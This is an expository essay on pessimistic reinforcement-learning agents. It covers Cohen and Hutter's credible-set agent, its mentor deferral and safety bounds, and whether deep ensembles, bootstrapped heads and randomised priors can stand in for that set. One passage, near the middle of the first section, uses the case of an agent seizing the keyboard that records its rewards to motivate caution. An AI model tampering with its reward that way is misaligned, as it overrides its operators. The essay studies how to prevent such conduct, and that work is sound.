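# Ensembles and approximate posteriors as substitutes for a pessimistic agent's set of credible world-models

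## The pessimistic agent and its set of credible world-models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

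A pessimistic agent holds several hypotheses about its environment, works out the reward each policy would earn under each hypothesis, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. This calculation can be done by hand for a short list of hypotheses but is infeasible for a rich one. Practitioners therefore replace the list with something that takes less computation, usually a handful of neural networks trained on the same task, and treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

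How much a pessimistic agent loses when an ensemble or approximate posterior replaces its full set of credible world-models depends on what that set did for it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised pessimistic agent and proves that it is very unlikely to be the first to cause a disaster, even one that its designers could not have described.

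### World-models, priors and posteriors

A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the action taken. Before any data arrive, the agent assigns each world-model ν a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. These weights are the prior. Bayes' rule then revises them in the light of the history h:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × (the probability under ν of the observations and rewards in h, given the actions)

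The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. The revised weights are the posterior. Many theorists choose a prior that favours simple hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)

 is one example: its Bayesian "Scientist AI" prefers theories that agree with the data and have short descriptions.

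To compare policies the agent needs a number for each policy π in each world-model ν. Cohen and Hutter use the expected discounted return,

V_ν^π(h) = (1 − γ) × E[ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … ]

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 as well. The factor (1 − γ) puts the value on the same scale, so a policy that earns 0.7 at every step has value 0.7.

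In a toy example, an agent faces a machine with a green button and a red one, and each press normally gives a reward of either 1 or 0.5. Nobody has ever pressed red. The agent considers three possible worlds. In world A, green gives 1 with probability 0.4 and red always gives 1. In world B, green gives 1 with probability 0.8 and red gives 1 with probability 0.6. World C is identical to A until someone first presses red, and from that press on every reward is 0.

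The agent starts with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on world-models A, B and C, presses green once, and receives 0.5. That payment had probability 0.6 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.6 in C. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.24, 0.10 and 0.06, and dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives the posterior in the table. The agent has only two policies, always pressing green or always pressing red, which keeps the arithmetic short.

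| World | Prior | Posterior | Value of green | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0 |

C has a quarter of A's weight both before and after the press. The two worlds agree on everything a green press can reveal, so no number of green presses would change this ratio.

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the three worlds. It values red at 0.80 and green at 0.75, so it presses red, even though it gives 15% weight to the hypothesis that pressing red ends all reward forever.

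### Keeping the credible models and taking the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent has one extra setting, a number β between 0 and 1. At each step it ranks the world-models by posterior weight and goes down the ranking, adding one model at a time, until the total weight of those it has taken exceeds β. These models form the credible set, M^β. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value that any model in the credible set gives it, and the agent follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

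π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π(h)

In the toy case with β = 0.8, world A's weight of 0.60 is too small, so the agent adds B, which brings the total to 0.85, and stops there. Over these two worlds, the worst value of green is 0.7 and the worst value of red is 0.8, so the agent presses red. With β = 0.9, a total of 0.85 is too small, so the agent also adds C. The worst value of green is still 0.7, but the worst value of red drops to 0, so the agent presses green.

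C had no influence at β = 0.8, but at β = 0.9 it can rule out an action by itself. Under averaging, C had a weight of only 15%, and because rewards cannot go below 0, its effect on the average was limited however bad its prediction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the difference with a committee whose members hold rival theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of them correct. A vote goes wrong whenever the correct member is in the minority, but the committee's highest forecast of harm is never lower than the correct member's.

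Cohen and Hutter motivate pessimism with a case in which human operators type the agent's rewards into a computer. Two world-models fit the history equally well. In the first, reward follows the operators' satisfaction, and in the second, it follows whatever the keyboard registers. Seizing the keyboard is an excellent plan under the second model. A pure Bayesian agent would gain from trying it to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its credible set assigns the plan a low value, because the operators would be dissatisfied and the first model therefore predicts low reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and ask readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

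### When the agent hands over to its mentor

Pessimism discourages experimentation. The toy agent presses green as long as C is in its credible set, and pressing green cannot reveal whether A or C is the true world. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose the action when the agent defers.

The agent keeps a second posterior for this purpose, over mentor-models, each a policy the mentor might be following. It updates those weights only on steps where the mentor acted. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes X, the value of that mentor-model's policy in that world-model. It compares X with Y, the highest pessimistic value of any policy, and Z, a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, the mentor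 chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero (Y = 0), which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing at random from a posterior, to decide when to ask the mentor. If some pair of world-model and mentor-model keeps a positive posterior weight and has a clearly higher value than the pessimistic policy, the agent will keep drawing that pair occasionally and deferring to the mentor. Once no such pair has any weight left, the agent eventually stops deferring.

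In the toy case with β = 0.9, Y is 0.7. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would press red. It draws A with probability 0.60, which makes X = 1.0, and it then defers if Z is below 0.3, a 15% chance. It draws B with probability 0.25, which makes X = 0.8 and the chance of deferring 5%. If it draws C, X is 0 and it never defers. Overall, it defers at this step about one time in ten. If the mentor then presses red and the machine pays 1, world C drops out because it gave that payment probability zero, and the weights of A and B become 0.8 and 0.2. The credible set at β = 0.9 is now A and B, and the agent presses red itself.

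### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Write μ for the true environment, π^m for the mentor's policy and θ_t for the probability of deferring at step t. The two performance results are:

lim inf [ V_μ^{π^β}(h) − V_μ^{π^m}(h) ] ≥ 0, with probability 1

θ_t → 0, with probability 1

In the long run, the pessimistic policy does at least as well as the mentor, and the agent asks the mentor less and less often. The policy can also do better. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. For any value of β, the agent ends up playing heads more than half the time.

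These results describe the limit and give no bound on the time needed to reach it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a rate for a successor agent, which falls short of its best mentor by a given margin on only a vanishing share of steps. The successor has no credible set and maximises an ordinary Bayesian average. Its models allow for rewards as low as −L, a large negative number, although real rewards stay between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on disaster can pull the average below the point at which a mentor takes over.

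The safety result concerns events. An event E is a set of histories that end in an action, such as "someone has just pressed red". Cohen and Hutter show that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the following holds at every step of the agent's life: if E has never happened, the agent does not make it happen. Either the mentor takes the action that first causes E, or E never occurs.

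Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), where μ_E is a world-model that is identical to μ until E first happens and gives zero reward from then on. In the toy case, world C is μ_E if A is the truth. The product in the denominator is therefore w(μ_E), and the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E), where 1 − β is the share of belief that the agent may ignore.

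A useful bound on the probability of failure requires β close to 1. In the toy case, w(μ_E) is 0.1. At β = 0.9 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, although the agent behaved well. At β = 0.99 the bound is 10%, and at 0.999 it is 1%. If the prior gave μ_E a weight of one in a million, a bound of 1% would require β to be within one part in a hundred million of 1. A prior that favours simplicity gives μ_E less weight when the event takes longer to describe, so the same bound requires a higher β.

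The designers need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened. The theorem covers every event below that limit, so they never have to write E down. For example, E may be "the agent has taken an action that the mentor would never take". If a program can check that condition within the limit, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero as β approaches 1.

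### Why μ_E stays in the set

Suppose that E has not happened yet. The models μ and μ_E have then given every observation and reward the same probability, so Bayes' rule has multiplied both weights by the same factors:

w(μ_E | h) = c_E · w(μ | h)

The models outside the credible set have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so any single model that weighs more than 1 − β must be in the set. Therefore, μ_E is in the set as long as c_E · w(μ | h) exceeds 1 − β.

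If a policy's next action would cause E, every reward from that action on is zero under μ_E, so the policy's pessimistic value is zero. If some other policy has a pessimistic value above zero, the agent prefers it. If none has, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. The agent does not cause E in either case.

Misleading data could still lower the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E. When the data come from μ, the inverse weight 1/w(μ | h) is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than one chance in c of ever multiplying by c, a buyer could hold the share until it did and profit on average. So the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to w(μ)/c is at most 1/c, and setting c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound.

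Experience increases only one of the two quantities in the denominator. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long opening stretch under the mentor's control would raise the weight of μ, so the agent could start with a much larger w(μ). The ratio c_E would not change, because μ_E explains that stretch as well as μ does. The safety result depends on the fact that no amount of uneventful data can discredit μ_E.

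A lemma in the same paper shows that, as data accumulate, the predictions of every model in the credible set converge on the truth for the policy the agent follows. The models may still differ about actions the agent does not take, and μ_E differs from μ only on those actions.

### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is that the class of world-models is countable and contains μ, and that the class of mentor-models contains the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter regard this as innocuous if the class is wide enough, for example all world-models that a program can approximate from below. For any narrower class the assumption matters, because the bound is vacuous if w(μ) is zero. Theorists who doubt that the class contains the truth have looked for other foundations. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes one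 in which a hypothesis may contain a set of possibilities that the agent does not average over, and the agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed value.

The class must also contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by taking all world-models that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program can check within the same limits. A program for μ_E then runs μ, checks for E at each step, and switches the reward to zero if E occurs. They note that any class would work if, for every model and every event of concern, it also contained the version of that model in which the event ends all reward.

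A lesser condition is that the operators must keep real rewards above some small positive number, so that the zero condition arises only finitely often. If they didn't, the performance results would fail but the safety result would still hold. The theorem places no limits on the mentor, so the agent's safety is limited by the mentor's own first moves.

The last problem is computation. The paper's algorithm approximates the posterior's scaling constant, which is an infinite sum, and then enumerates every possible future up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so an agent with two actions, two observations and two rewards must enumerate 8^459 futures, a number with 415 digits. Bengio and colleagues, who use a closely related set of high-posterior theories, say that approximating such a set is much harder than approximating the posterior itself.

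Cohen and Hutter accepted this drawback. They wrote that tractable approximations of pessimism "may preserve these results in practice, or perhaps even in theory". Cohen was more guarded in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020), where he acknowledged that people might never find an approximation that preserves the safety results. He also questioned how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to trust, since it might never become much better than its mentor. Rohin Shah replied that it was unclear whether any method that knows nothing of human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Six years later, Ebtekar and Cohen still list computable approximations of their successor agent as future work.

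The proof's safety argument would still hold if most of the credible set were removed, as long as μ_E remained. A substitute built from a few trained networks doesn't rank its members by posterior weight or guarantee that the truth is among them, and the networks are trained on data in which E never occurred. The test for each method below is whether at least one of its models fits everything the agent has seen and still predicts ruin after the action nobody has tried.

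## How many samples from an exact posterior it takes to find the cautious model

On the most favourable reading of an ensemble, its M members are independent draws from the exact posterior, though trained networks may not resemble such draws at all. The agent uses these M models in place of the credible set, so a policy's value is the lowest value that any of them gives it.

After one green press, the toy agent gives a weight of 0.15 to world C, in which pressing red ends all reward. Five draws from the posterior all miss C with probability 0.85^5, or 44%, and in nearly all of those cases the agent presses red. The draws include C the other 56% of the time, and this chance rises with the number of draws, M. The credible set, by contrast, always contains C at β = 0.9 and never contains it at β = 0.8.

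### When only μ_E predicts ruin

μ_E has far less weight in a rich model class than C has in the toy example. Suppose the true environment μ has posterior weight 1/2 and c_E is 1/1024, the factor by which a simplicity prior discounts ten extra bits of description. Ten bits is short for a clause that defines a catastrophe, since it is only enough to pick one item from a list of 1,024. With these values, μ_E has weight 1/2048, and the proof that it stays in the credible set requires β above 1 − 1/2048, or about 0.9995.

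M draws all miss a model of weight p with probability (1 − p)^M. Five draws miss μ_E 99.8% of the time. A 95% chance of drawing a model at least once requires M to be about 3/p, which is 6,134 draws for μ_E. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles that number, so an event that takes twenty bits to describe instead of ten requires about 6.3 million draws.

Ranking the models takes fewer entries than sampling them. At most 2,047 other models can weigh as much as μ_E, so a ranked list reaches it by the 2,048th place. The sampler draws the heavy models repeatedly, and about half of its 6,134 draws are copies of μ. Exact draws may also be no easier to make than the list. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for a single draw picks a random number between 0 and 1, adds models in order of rank until their total weight exceeds that number, and returns the last model added. A program that can do this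 can also build the credible set.

The 5% chance of missing μ_E applies to a single decision. If the agent takes fresh draws at every step, and E is always available and tempting, then after 14 steps it has probably missed μ_E at least once. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over a million steps, it needs about 34,000 draws per step. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives a single bound for the agent's whole life. An agent that kept its first draws permanently would risk a miss only once, but as data arrived they would stop being draws from its current posterior.

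### How much of the posterior lies below the lowest draw

A more general measure is the share of the posterior that gives a policy a lower value than every ensemble member does. Suppose the policy is fixed before any models are drawn. Each world-model gives it a value, so the posterior over models is also a distribution over values, which we assume is continuous so that ties never occur. If one more model is drawn after the M members, all M + 1 values come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The extra value is therefore the lowest with probability 1/(M + 1), which is also the expected share of the posterior below the minimum of the first M.

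On average, a sixth of the posterior mass therefore lies below the minimum of five members, and a twentieth lies below the minimum of nineteen. Taking the minimum over nineteen members is not equivalent to using a credible set with β = 0.95, because the credible set omits the models with the least weight, whatever they predict, while the sampled minimum omits the models that give the policy the lowest values, which are the ones a pessimist wants.

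The share of the posterior below the ensemble's minimum also varies widely around its average. It exceeds 5% in 77% of five-member ensembles and in 38% of nineteen-member ones. Control engineers who optimise a design against N random draws of an uncertain quantity face the same problem. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) treats the share of cases that violate the finished design as a random variable. It also shows that the design's objective value lies between that of a full worst-case design and, with high probability, that of a design with a fixed limit on violations.

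### Any model that predicts ruin will do

The figure of 6,134 draws applies if the agent must find μ_E itself, but that requirement is arguably too strict. Any model that gives the dangerous policy a lower value than some safe alternative will steer the agent away from it, even if the model is wrong about the details. The relevant p is the total weight of all such models, which may be much larger than 1/2048.

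| Total weight of the models that predict a bad result | Chance that five draws miss them all | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 15% (world C in the toy) | 44% | 19 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1/1025 | 99.5% | 3,070 |
| 1/2048 | 99.8% | 6,134 |

The keyboard example belongs near the top of the table because its cautious model is the ordinary one, in which reward follows the operators' satisfaction. In his forum post, Cohen expected this case to need a much lower β than the event "everyone is probably about to be dead". If the ordinary model had a weight of 30%, nine draws would have about a 96% chance of including it at least once.

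Nuclear engineers bound the outcome of an accident by running a simulation with random inputs and taking the most extreme result. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, which applies the method to loss-of-coolant accidents, the most extreme of N runs bounds a fraction γ of all results with confidence 1 − γ^N, so 59 runs are enough to bound 95% of results with 95% confidence. This number applies to a design that the engineers fixed before the runs. If they optimise the design on the same draws, the sufficient number grows with the number of adjustable variables. For ten variables and the same two percentages, the bound in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives 520 draws.

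So the defence depends on whether p is nearer to 5% or to one in a thousand, which the prior partly determines. Suppose that for every model ν the class also contains ν_E, the version in which E ends all reward, at 1/1024 of its weight. As with μ and μ_E, the data cannot change that ratio before E happens, so until then the ruin versions together hold at least 1/1025 of the posterior. This minimum is only about twice the weight of μ_E in the example, and finding a ruin version would still take about 3,070 draws.

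Anything above the minimum must come from models in which a broader event than E ends reward. Such models can have short descriptions. On a machine with fifty buttons, "reward ends if anyone presses a button other than green" takes no more words than a rule that singles out red. But evidence can refute broad models. One harmless press of blue rules out this one but not the model that names only red. Cohen and Hutter observe that in a complex environment an agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, so a model in which anything new ends reward would be refuted almost at once.

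Data from the mentor therefore make a cautious model easier to include in the credible set but harder to find by sampling. A long stretch of mentor-led actions raises w(μ), as Cohen and Hutter recommend. If w(μ) rises from 1/2 to nearly 1, the weight of μ_E roughly doubles, and the β that the proof needs falls from 0.9995 to about 0.9990. The same stretch tests many new actions and finds them harmless, which rules out models that predict ruin from a broad range of new actions. If p falls from 5% to 1/1025 as a result, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of drawing a cautious model rises from 59 to 3,070.

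### Averaging the draws or taking their minimum

Many methods average an action's value over posterior samples instead of taking the minimum. Suppose that in the toy case four of five draws are A and one is C. Red's average value is 0.8 and green's is 0.7, so an averaging agent presses red. Red's minimum value is 0, so a pessimistic agent presses green. The averaging agent would press green only if at least two of the five draws were C.

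Extra draws also affect the average and the minimum differently. The average converges to the posterior mean, so more members make it more accurate without making the agent more cautious. The minimum can only fall as members are added, and it approaches the worst value that any model with positive weight allows. M therefore controls caution as well as accuracy, and it has no natural stopping point. A sample of 6,134 draws has a 46% chance of including a model of weight 1/10,000, which a credible set might have left out. Too much caution can do harm, and Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Chris Gaskett (2003) that found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

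An agent that averages over its models can be cautious if the models allow very large losses, as in Ebtekar and Cohen's successor agent, but rare, catastrophic models are hard to sample however the agent combines the draws. Suppose a policy is worth 1 in every model except one of weight 1/2048, where it is worth −10,000. The exact average is about −3.9, so an agent that could compute it would refuse the policy. But the average of five draws is 1 in 99.8% of cases.

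Sampling a model that is optimistic enough is easier than sampling one that is cautious enough. An optimistic agent needs only a draw about as favourable as the truth, which a posterior that has learned anything will often supply, whereas a pessimistic agent needs a draw much worse than the truth about an action nobody has tried. Even the optimistic agent may use many draws. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) describes an agent that explores by planning as if it could choose among several posterior draws for each action. For every state and action, its guarantee uses a number of draws roughly proportional to the number of states, which is far more than a handful in an environment with hundreds of states.

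### When the truth lies outside the class

So far we have assumed that μ is one of the models the device can draw, an assumption theorists call realizability. Suppose instead that, in the toy after its single green press, green really pays 1 with probability 0.7. None of the three worlds has this rate, which is 0.4 in A and C and 0.8 in B. If 70 of the next 100 green presses pay 1, those results are 2^70/3^30, or about 5.7 million, times as likely under B as under A or C. C's weight drops to roughly one in ten million, and a sampler would need almost 29 million draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

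Nobody has pressed red in the meantime, and C has lost its weight because it was wrong about green. If A had been the true model, the martingale bound would have put the chance of such a collapse at less than one in a million, but the bound does not apply when the data come from a world outside the class. The toy agent survives only because B happens to assign green a higher value than red.

Giving B a ruin version too fixes this. If B_E has a quarter of B's weight, as C has a quarter of A's, the ruin versions hold a fifth of the posterior whichever world best fits the green presses. This calculation doesn't depend on the true environment. In a class where every ν has a ν_E at 1/1024 of its weight, a credible set with β above about 0.9991 must contain at least one model that predicts ruin, even if every model is false. Five draws from the same posterior may still miss all such models 99.5%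 of the time.

Without μ in the model class, Cohen and Hutter's proof that the agent matches its mentor no longer holds, because it relies on the top models converging on the truth, which they cannot do if none of them is close to it. The protection against delayed harm is also lost. Cohen notes in the forum post that "an action that will probably cause E later" is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it, but only if the event is simple enough to compute. Checking whether an action is such an event requires predicting what the world will do after it, and a program can hardly do that reliably if no program in the class matches the world.

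In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning without assuming that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses. She gave one reason to expect that assumption to fail in an earlier AXRP interview (2021). An agent is part of its environment, so a complete model would have to include the agent, and an agent that tries to model itself perfectly falls into an infinite loop. This reasoning applies to any ensemble that runs on a computer inside the world it models.

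When Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism online in 2020, Cohen remarked that his thinking had been very similar. Kosoy disagreed after reading part of his paper. She saw pessimism as a way to avoid traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo, while assuming realizability. She said infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and is largely separate from the problem of traps. Cohen accepted that his results assume realizability but said his rule for choosing actions still resembled hers. Kosoy agreed that both maximise a minimum and that someone might find a way to merge them.

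The rules are similar, but they take the minimum over different things. Every model in Cohen and Hutter's credible set makes a definite prediction for every action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For the toy machine, one could be "green pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and red may do anything". This hypothesis is true of the machine that pays at a rate of 0.7, although A, B and C are all false of that machine. The hypothesis guarantees 0.4 for green and nothing for red, so the agent presses green, and no amount of evidence about green will rule out ruin after red.

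Each member of a finite ensemble of complete models has to assign red a value at random, and the result depends on the distribution those values come from. If five members each drew a value uniformly between 0 and 1, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one fell below green's 0.7. If they were drawn from the simplicity prior, which gives ruin a probability of 1/2048 and otherwise assigns red a high value, there would be a 99.8% chance that none did. Both ensembles fit the green presses equally well. Infra-Bayesianism avoids choosing a distribution by minimising over the whole range, but its guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis to be true of the world, and a hypothesis that leaves the value of every action open guarantees nothing for any of them.

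## How ensembles, bootstrapped heads and dropout produce a set of models

No method in common use draws from an exact posterior. Engineers instead add randomness to the training or use of a neural network and treat the varying results as a set of models. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that turns an ordinary model into a set of predictors by inserting random layers or duplicating parts of the network, and that offers worst-case rules for turning the set into a decision. Such a rule can help only if the models make different predictions about actions nobody has tried, which depends on where the randomness enters.

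### A two-button regression

Suppose the agent at the two-button machine has now pressed green four times and received 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. Nobody has pressed red. Code green as x = 0 and red as x = 1, and take the smallest possible network, a straight line:

f(x) = a + b·x

The model predicts a reward of a for green and a + b for red. The numbers a and b are its weights; a real network may have millions. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the squared error on the data. All four data points are green (x = 0), so the error does not depend on b. Gradient descent therefore moves a to the average reward, 0.75, and leaves b at its random starting value.

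An exact Bayesian calculation gives a benchmark. Let a and b have normal priors with means 0.5 and 0, each with standard deviation 0.25. Let the reward noise also have standard deviation 0.25, which is correct for a reward that is 0.5 or 1 with equal chance. The prior for a counts as much as one extra press with a reward of 0.5, so the posterior mean of a is 3.5/5 = 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The posterior for b equals its prior. Red therefore has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and half of the posterior weight is on models in which red has a lower value than green.

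### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks with the same architecture, and recommend M = 5. Each network gets its own random starting weights, sees the whole dataset in its own random order, and trains without any contact with the others. For regression, each has two outputs, a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted variance σ²(x), and training minimises

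½·log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

averaged over the data. A network can lower this loss by predicting a large variance where its mean is often wrong. An optional extra step also trains on slightly shifted copies of the inputs, moved by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss, which smooths the predictions. The ensemble then gives every member equal weight:

μ*(x) = (1/M) Σ μ_m(x)

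σ*²(x) = (1/M) Σ [σ²_m(x) + μ_m(x)²] − μ*(x)²

The second line equals the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means. The variance of the means is the disagreement. A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and use only the variance of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that, on twenty points from a noisy cubic curve, this shortcut gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variance as well.

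In the two-button example, every member ends with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0625 for green. If the five starting slopes were 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and −0.15, the members would predict means of 0.95, 0.35, 0.85, 1.00 and 0.60 for red. The average is 0.75, the same as for green, but the minimum is 0.35, so a pessimist presses green. The members make identical predictions for green, although four presses leave real doubt about it, and their predictions for red differ only because their starting weights did. Engineers usually choose the spread of those weights to make training stable, not to express a belief about untried actions.

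Many training recipes also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The data don't constrain b, so after enough training the penalty shrinks every member's slope to zero. All five members then assign red the same value as green, so they agree about red even though nobody has pressed it.

Each member is a world-model in a limited sense because it gives only a probability distribution for the reward after each button. In a richer environment, it would also have to predict the next observation.

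The form of the network also limits which worlds a member can describe. The line f takes only the current button as input, so it predicts the same reward for green before and after somebody presses red. It therefore cannot express world C, in which pressing red ends all reward, whatever the values of a and b. Adding an input z, equal to 1 once somebody has pressed red, would allow this, with f = a + b·x + c·z. In the data z is always 0, so c also keeps its starting value. A member predicts no reward for green after a red press only if its c is −0.75 or lower. If c starts with a standard deviation of 0.25, only about one member in 740 has such a value, though milder drops are common enough to make this small agent cautious.

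Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. They wrote that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is in the class and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when the true model is outside the class. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews a Bayesian interpretation that others have since proposed. Different random starts lead to different basins (regions of good weights separated by poor ones), so the ensemble roughly averages over several peaks of the posterior. The review adds that the method still lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches. Training may reach a basin more or less often than the basin's posterior weight implies.

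Training, storage and prediction all cost M times as much as for one network. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel.

### Resampling the data

The bootstrap is a statistical technique for measuring the uncertainty of an estimate. It draws N points at random from a dataset of N points, putting each back after drawing it, and recomputes the estimate. Repeating this many times gives a spread of estimates. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network trains on its own resampled dataset.

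In the example, a resample of four presses may contain from zero to four that paid 1, so a takes values between 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.125, close to the exact 0.11. Resampling therefore restores the doubt about green that the deep ensemble lost. It adds no doubt about red, because no resample contains a red press either.

For deep networks, resampling often does more harm than good. A resample of a large dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct points, so each member learns from less data. A model with a single best fit needs resampling, because otherwise all members would be identical. Deep networks have many local optima, so random starting weights already make the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling worsened performance in their experiments, so they trained every member on all the data.

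On small, noisy datasets, however, there is evidence that resampling helps. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, trained 50 small networks on 20 noisy points with a gap in the middle and reported that resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used eleven evenly spaced points, ten with a target of 0 and the rightmost with a target of 5. An ensemble without resampling fitted all eleven points and had almost no spread anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble had a wide spread to the right, because about 35% of resamples miss the last point. Its spread to the left was almost zero, because every resampled point there has a target of 0.

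Osband and colleagues (2018) concluded that an agent that has only ever seen zero reward will not predict positive reward, however often it resamples its data. They were concerned with exploration, but the argument also applies to caution, because resampling data that contain no disaster cannot produce one.

Cross-validation also gives each network different data, and researchers often confuse the resulting networks with a deep ensemble. Five-fold cross-validation splits a dataset into five parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part for each, to estimate accuracy on unseen cases. Developers then often keep the five networks as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in scans, and found that seven called cross-validation models a deep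 ensemble.

Kirscher and colleagues then compared five fold models, each trained on 80% of the data, with five networks trained on all of it from different seeds. Accuracy was almost the same on all three datasets, but the seed ensemble's confidence matched its accuracy better. The fold models' disagreement followed disagreement between human annotators more closely on two of the datasets. The researchers' explanation is that fold disagreement mixes uncertainty about the model with the effect of leaving out data. In the two-button example, leaving out one press gives a green average of 0.67 or 0.83, so four fold models disagree about green, while four seed models would agree.

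### Bootstrapped heads

Training ten separate networks takes a lot of computation, so Osband and colleagues (2016) let them share most of their layers. Their agent, bootstrapped DQN, plays Atari video games and extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return that will follow each action. The layers that process the screen form a single trunk, and K = 10 output heads branch off it. A random mask, stored with each experience, determines which heads train on it. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each game and, until the game ends, takes the actions that head estimates will have the highest return.

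The heads together cause larger updates to the trunk's weights than one head would, and in some games this made learning converge too early. Dividing each head's contribution by K gave the best final scores but slowed early learning. Training took less than 20% longer than for an ordinary DQN.

In the Atari version, Osband and colleagues (2016) trained every head on all the data instead of resampling it, because withholding data would have required more training passes and the agent performed about equally well whatever share each head saw. They suggested that the heads still differed because each starts from its own random weights and learns from its own forecasts of later reward, so small initial differences can grow. They also suggested that resampling would reveal little noise because the games are deterministic.

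A shared trunk makes the heads' errors correlated, a drawback that the paper describes as "lower diversity between heads". In the example, suppose the trunk computes a single feature, h(x) = t·x, and head k predicts a_k + b_k·h(x). The difference between red and green is then t·b_k. If t is 0.1 and the head slopes are those of the five-member ensemble, red's values range from 0.71 to 0.775 instead of from 0.35 to 1.00. If t is 0, the heads agree exactly. The heads can disagree about how much the feature matters, but they all use the same feature difference between the two buttons. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a continuum of designs, in which branching later saves more computation but gives less diversity.

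A bootstrapped head predicts a return directly instead of modelling the world, and its predictions may not all be possible in any single environment. A pessimistic agent can still take the minimum over heads, because it needs only the policy's return. Osband and colleagues (2016) suggested that the heads' votes could help where a poorly understood action is dangerous. Consistency over time also matters. On a chain of states that rewards only a long run of correct moves, an agent that kept one head for a whole episode learned the task, but a variant that switched heads at every step did not.

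The Bayesian argument for bootstrapped heads is that each head approximates a draw from the posterior over value functions, with the random starting weights as the prior. Osband and colleagues (2016) said that this prior worked in their experiments but would not work everywhere.

### Randomised prior functions

Osband and colleagues (2018) made the prior explicit. For each member k, their algorithm

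1. perturbs the data, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling;
2. draws a random function p_k, usually a network with random weights, and never trains it;
3. trains a second network f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits the perturbed data;
4. uses f_k + p_k for all predictions.

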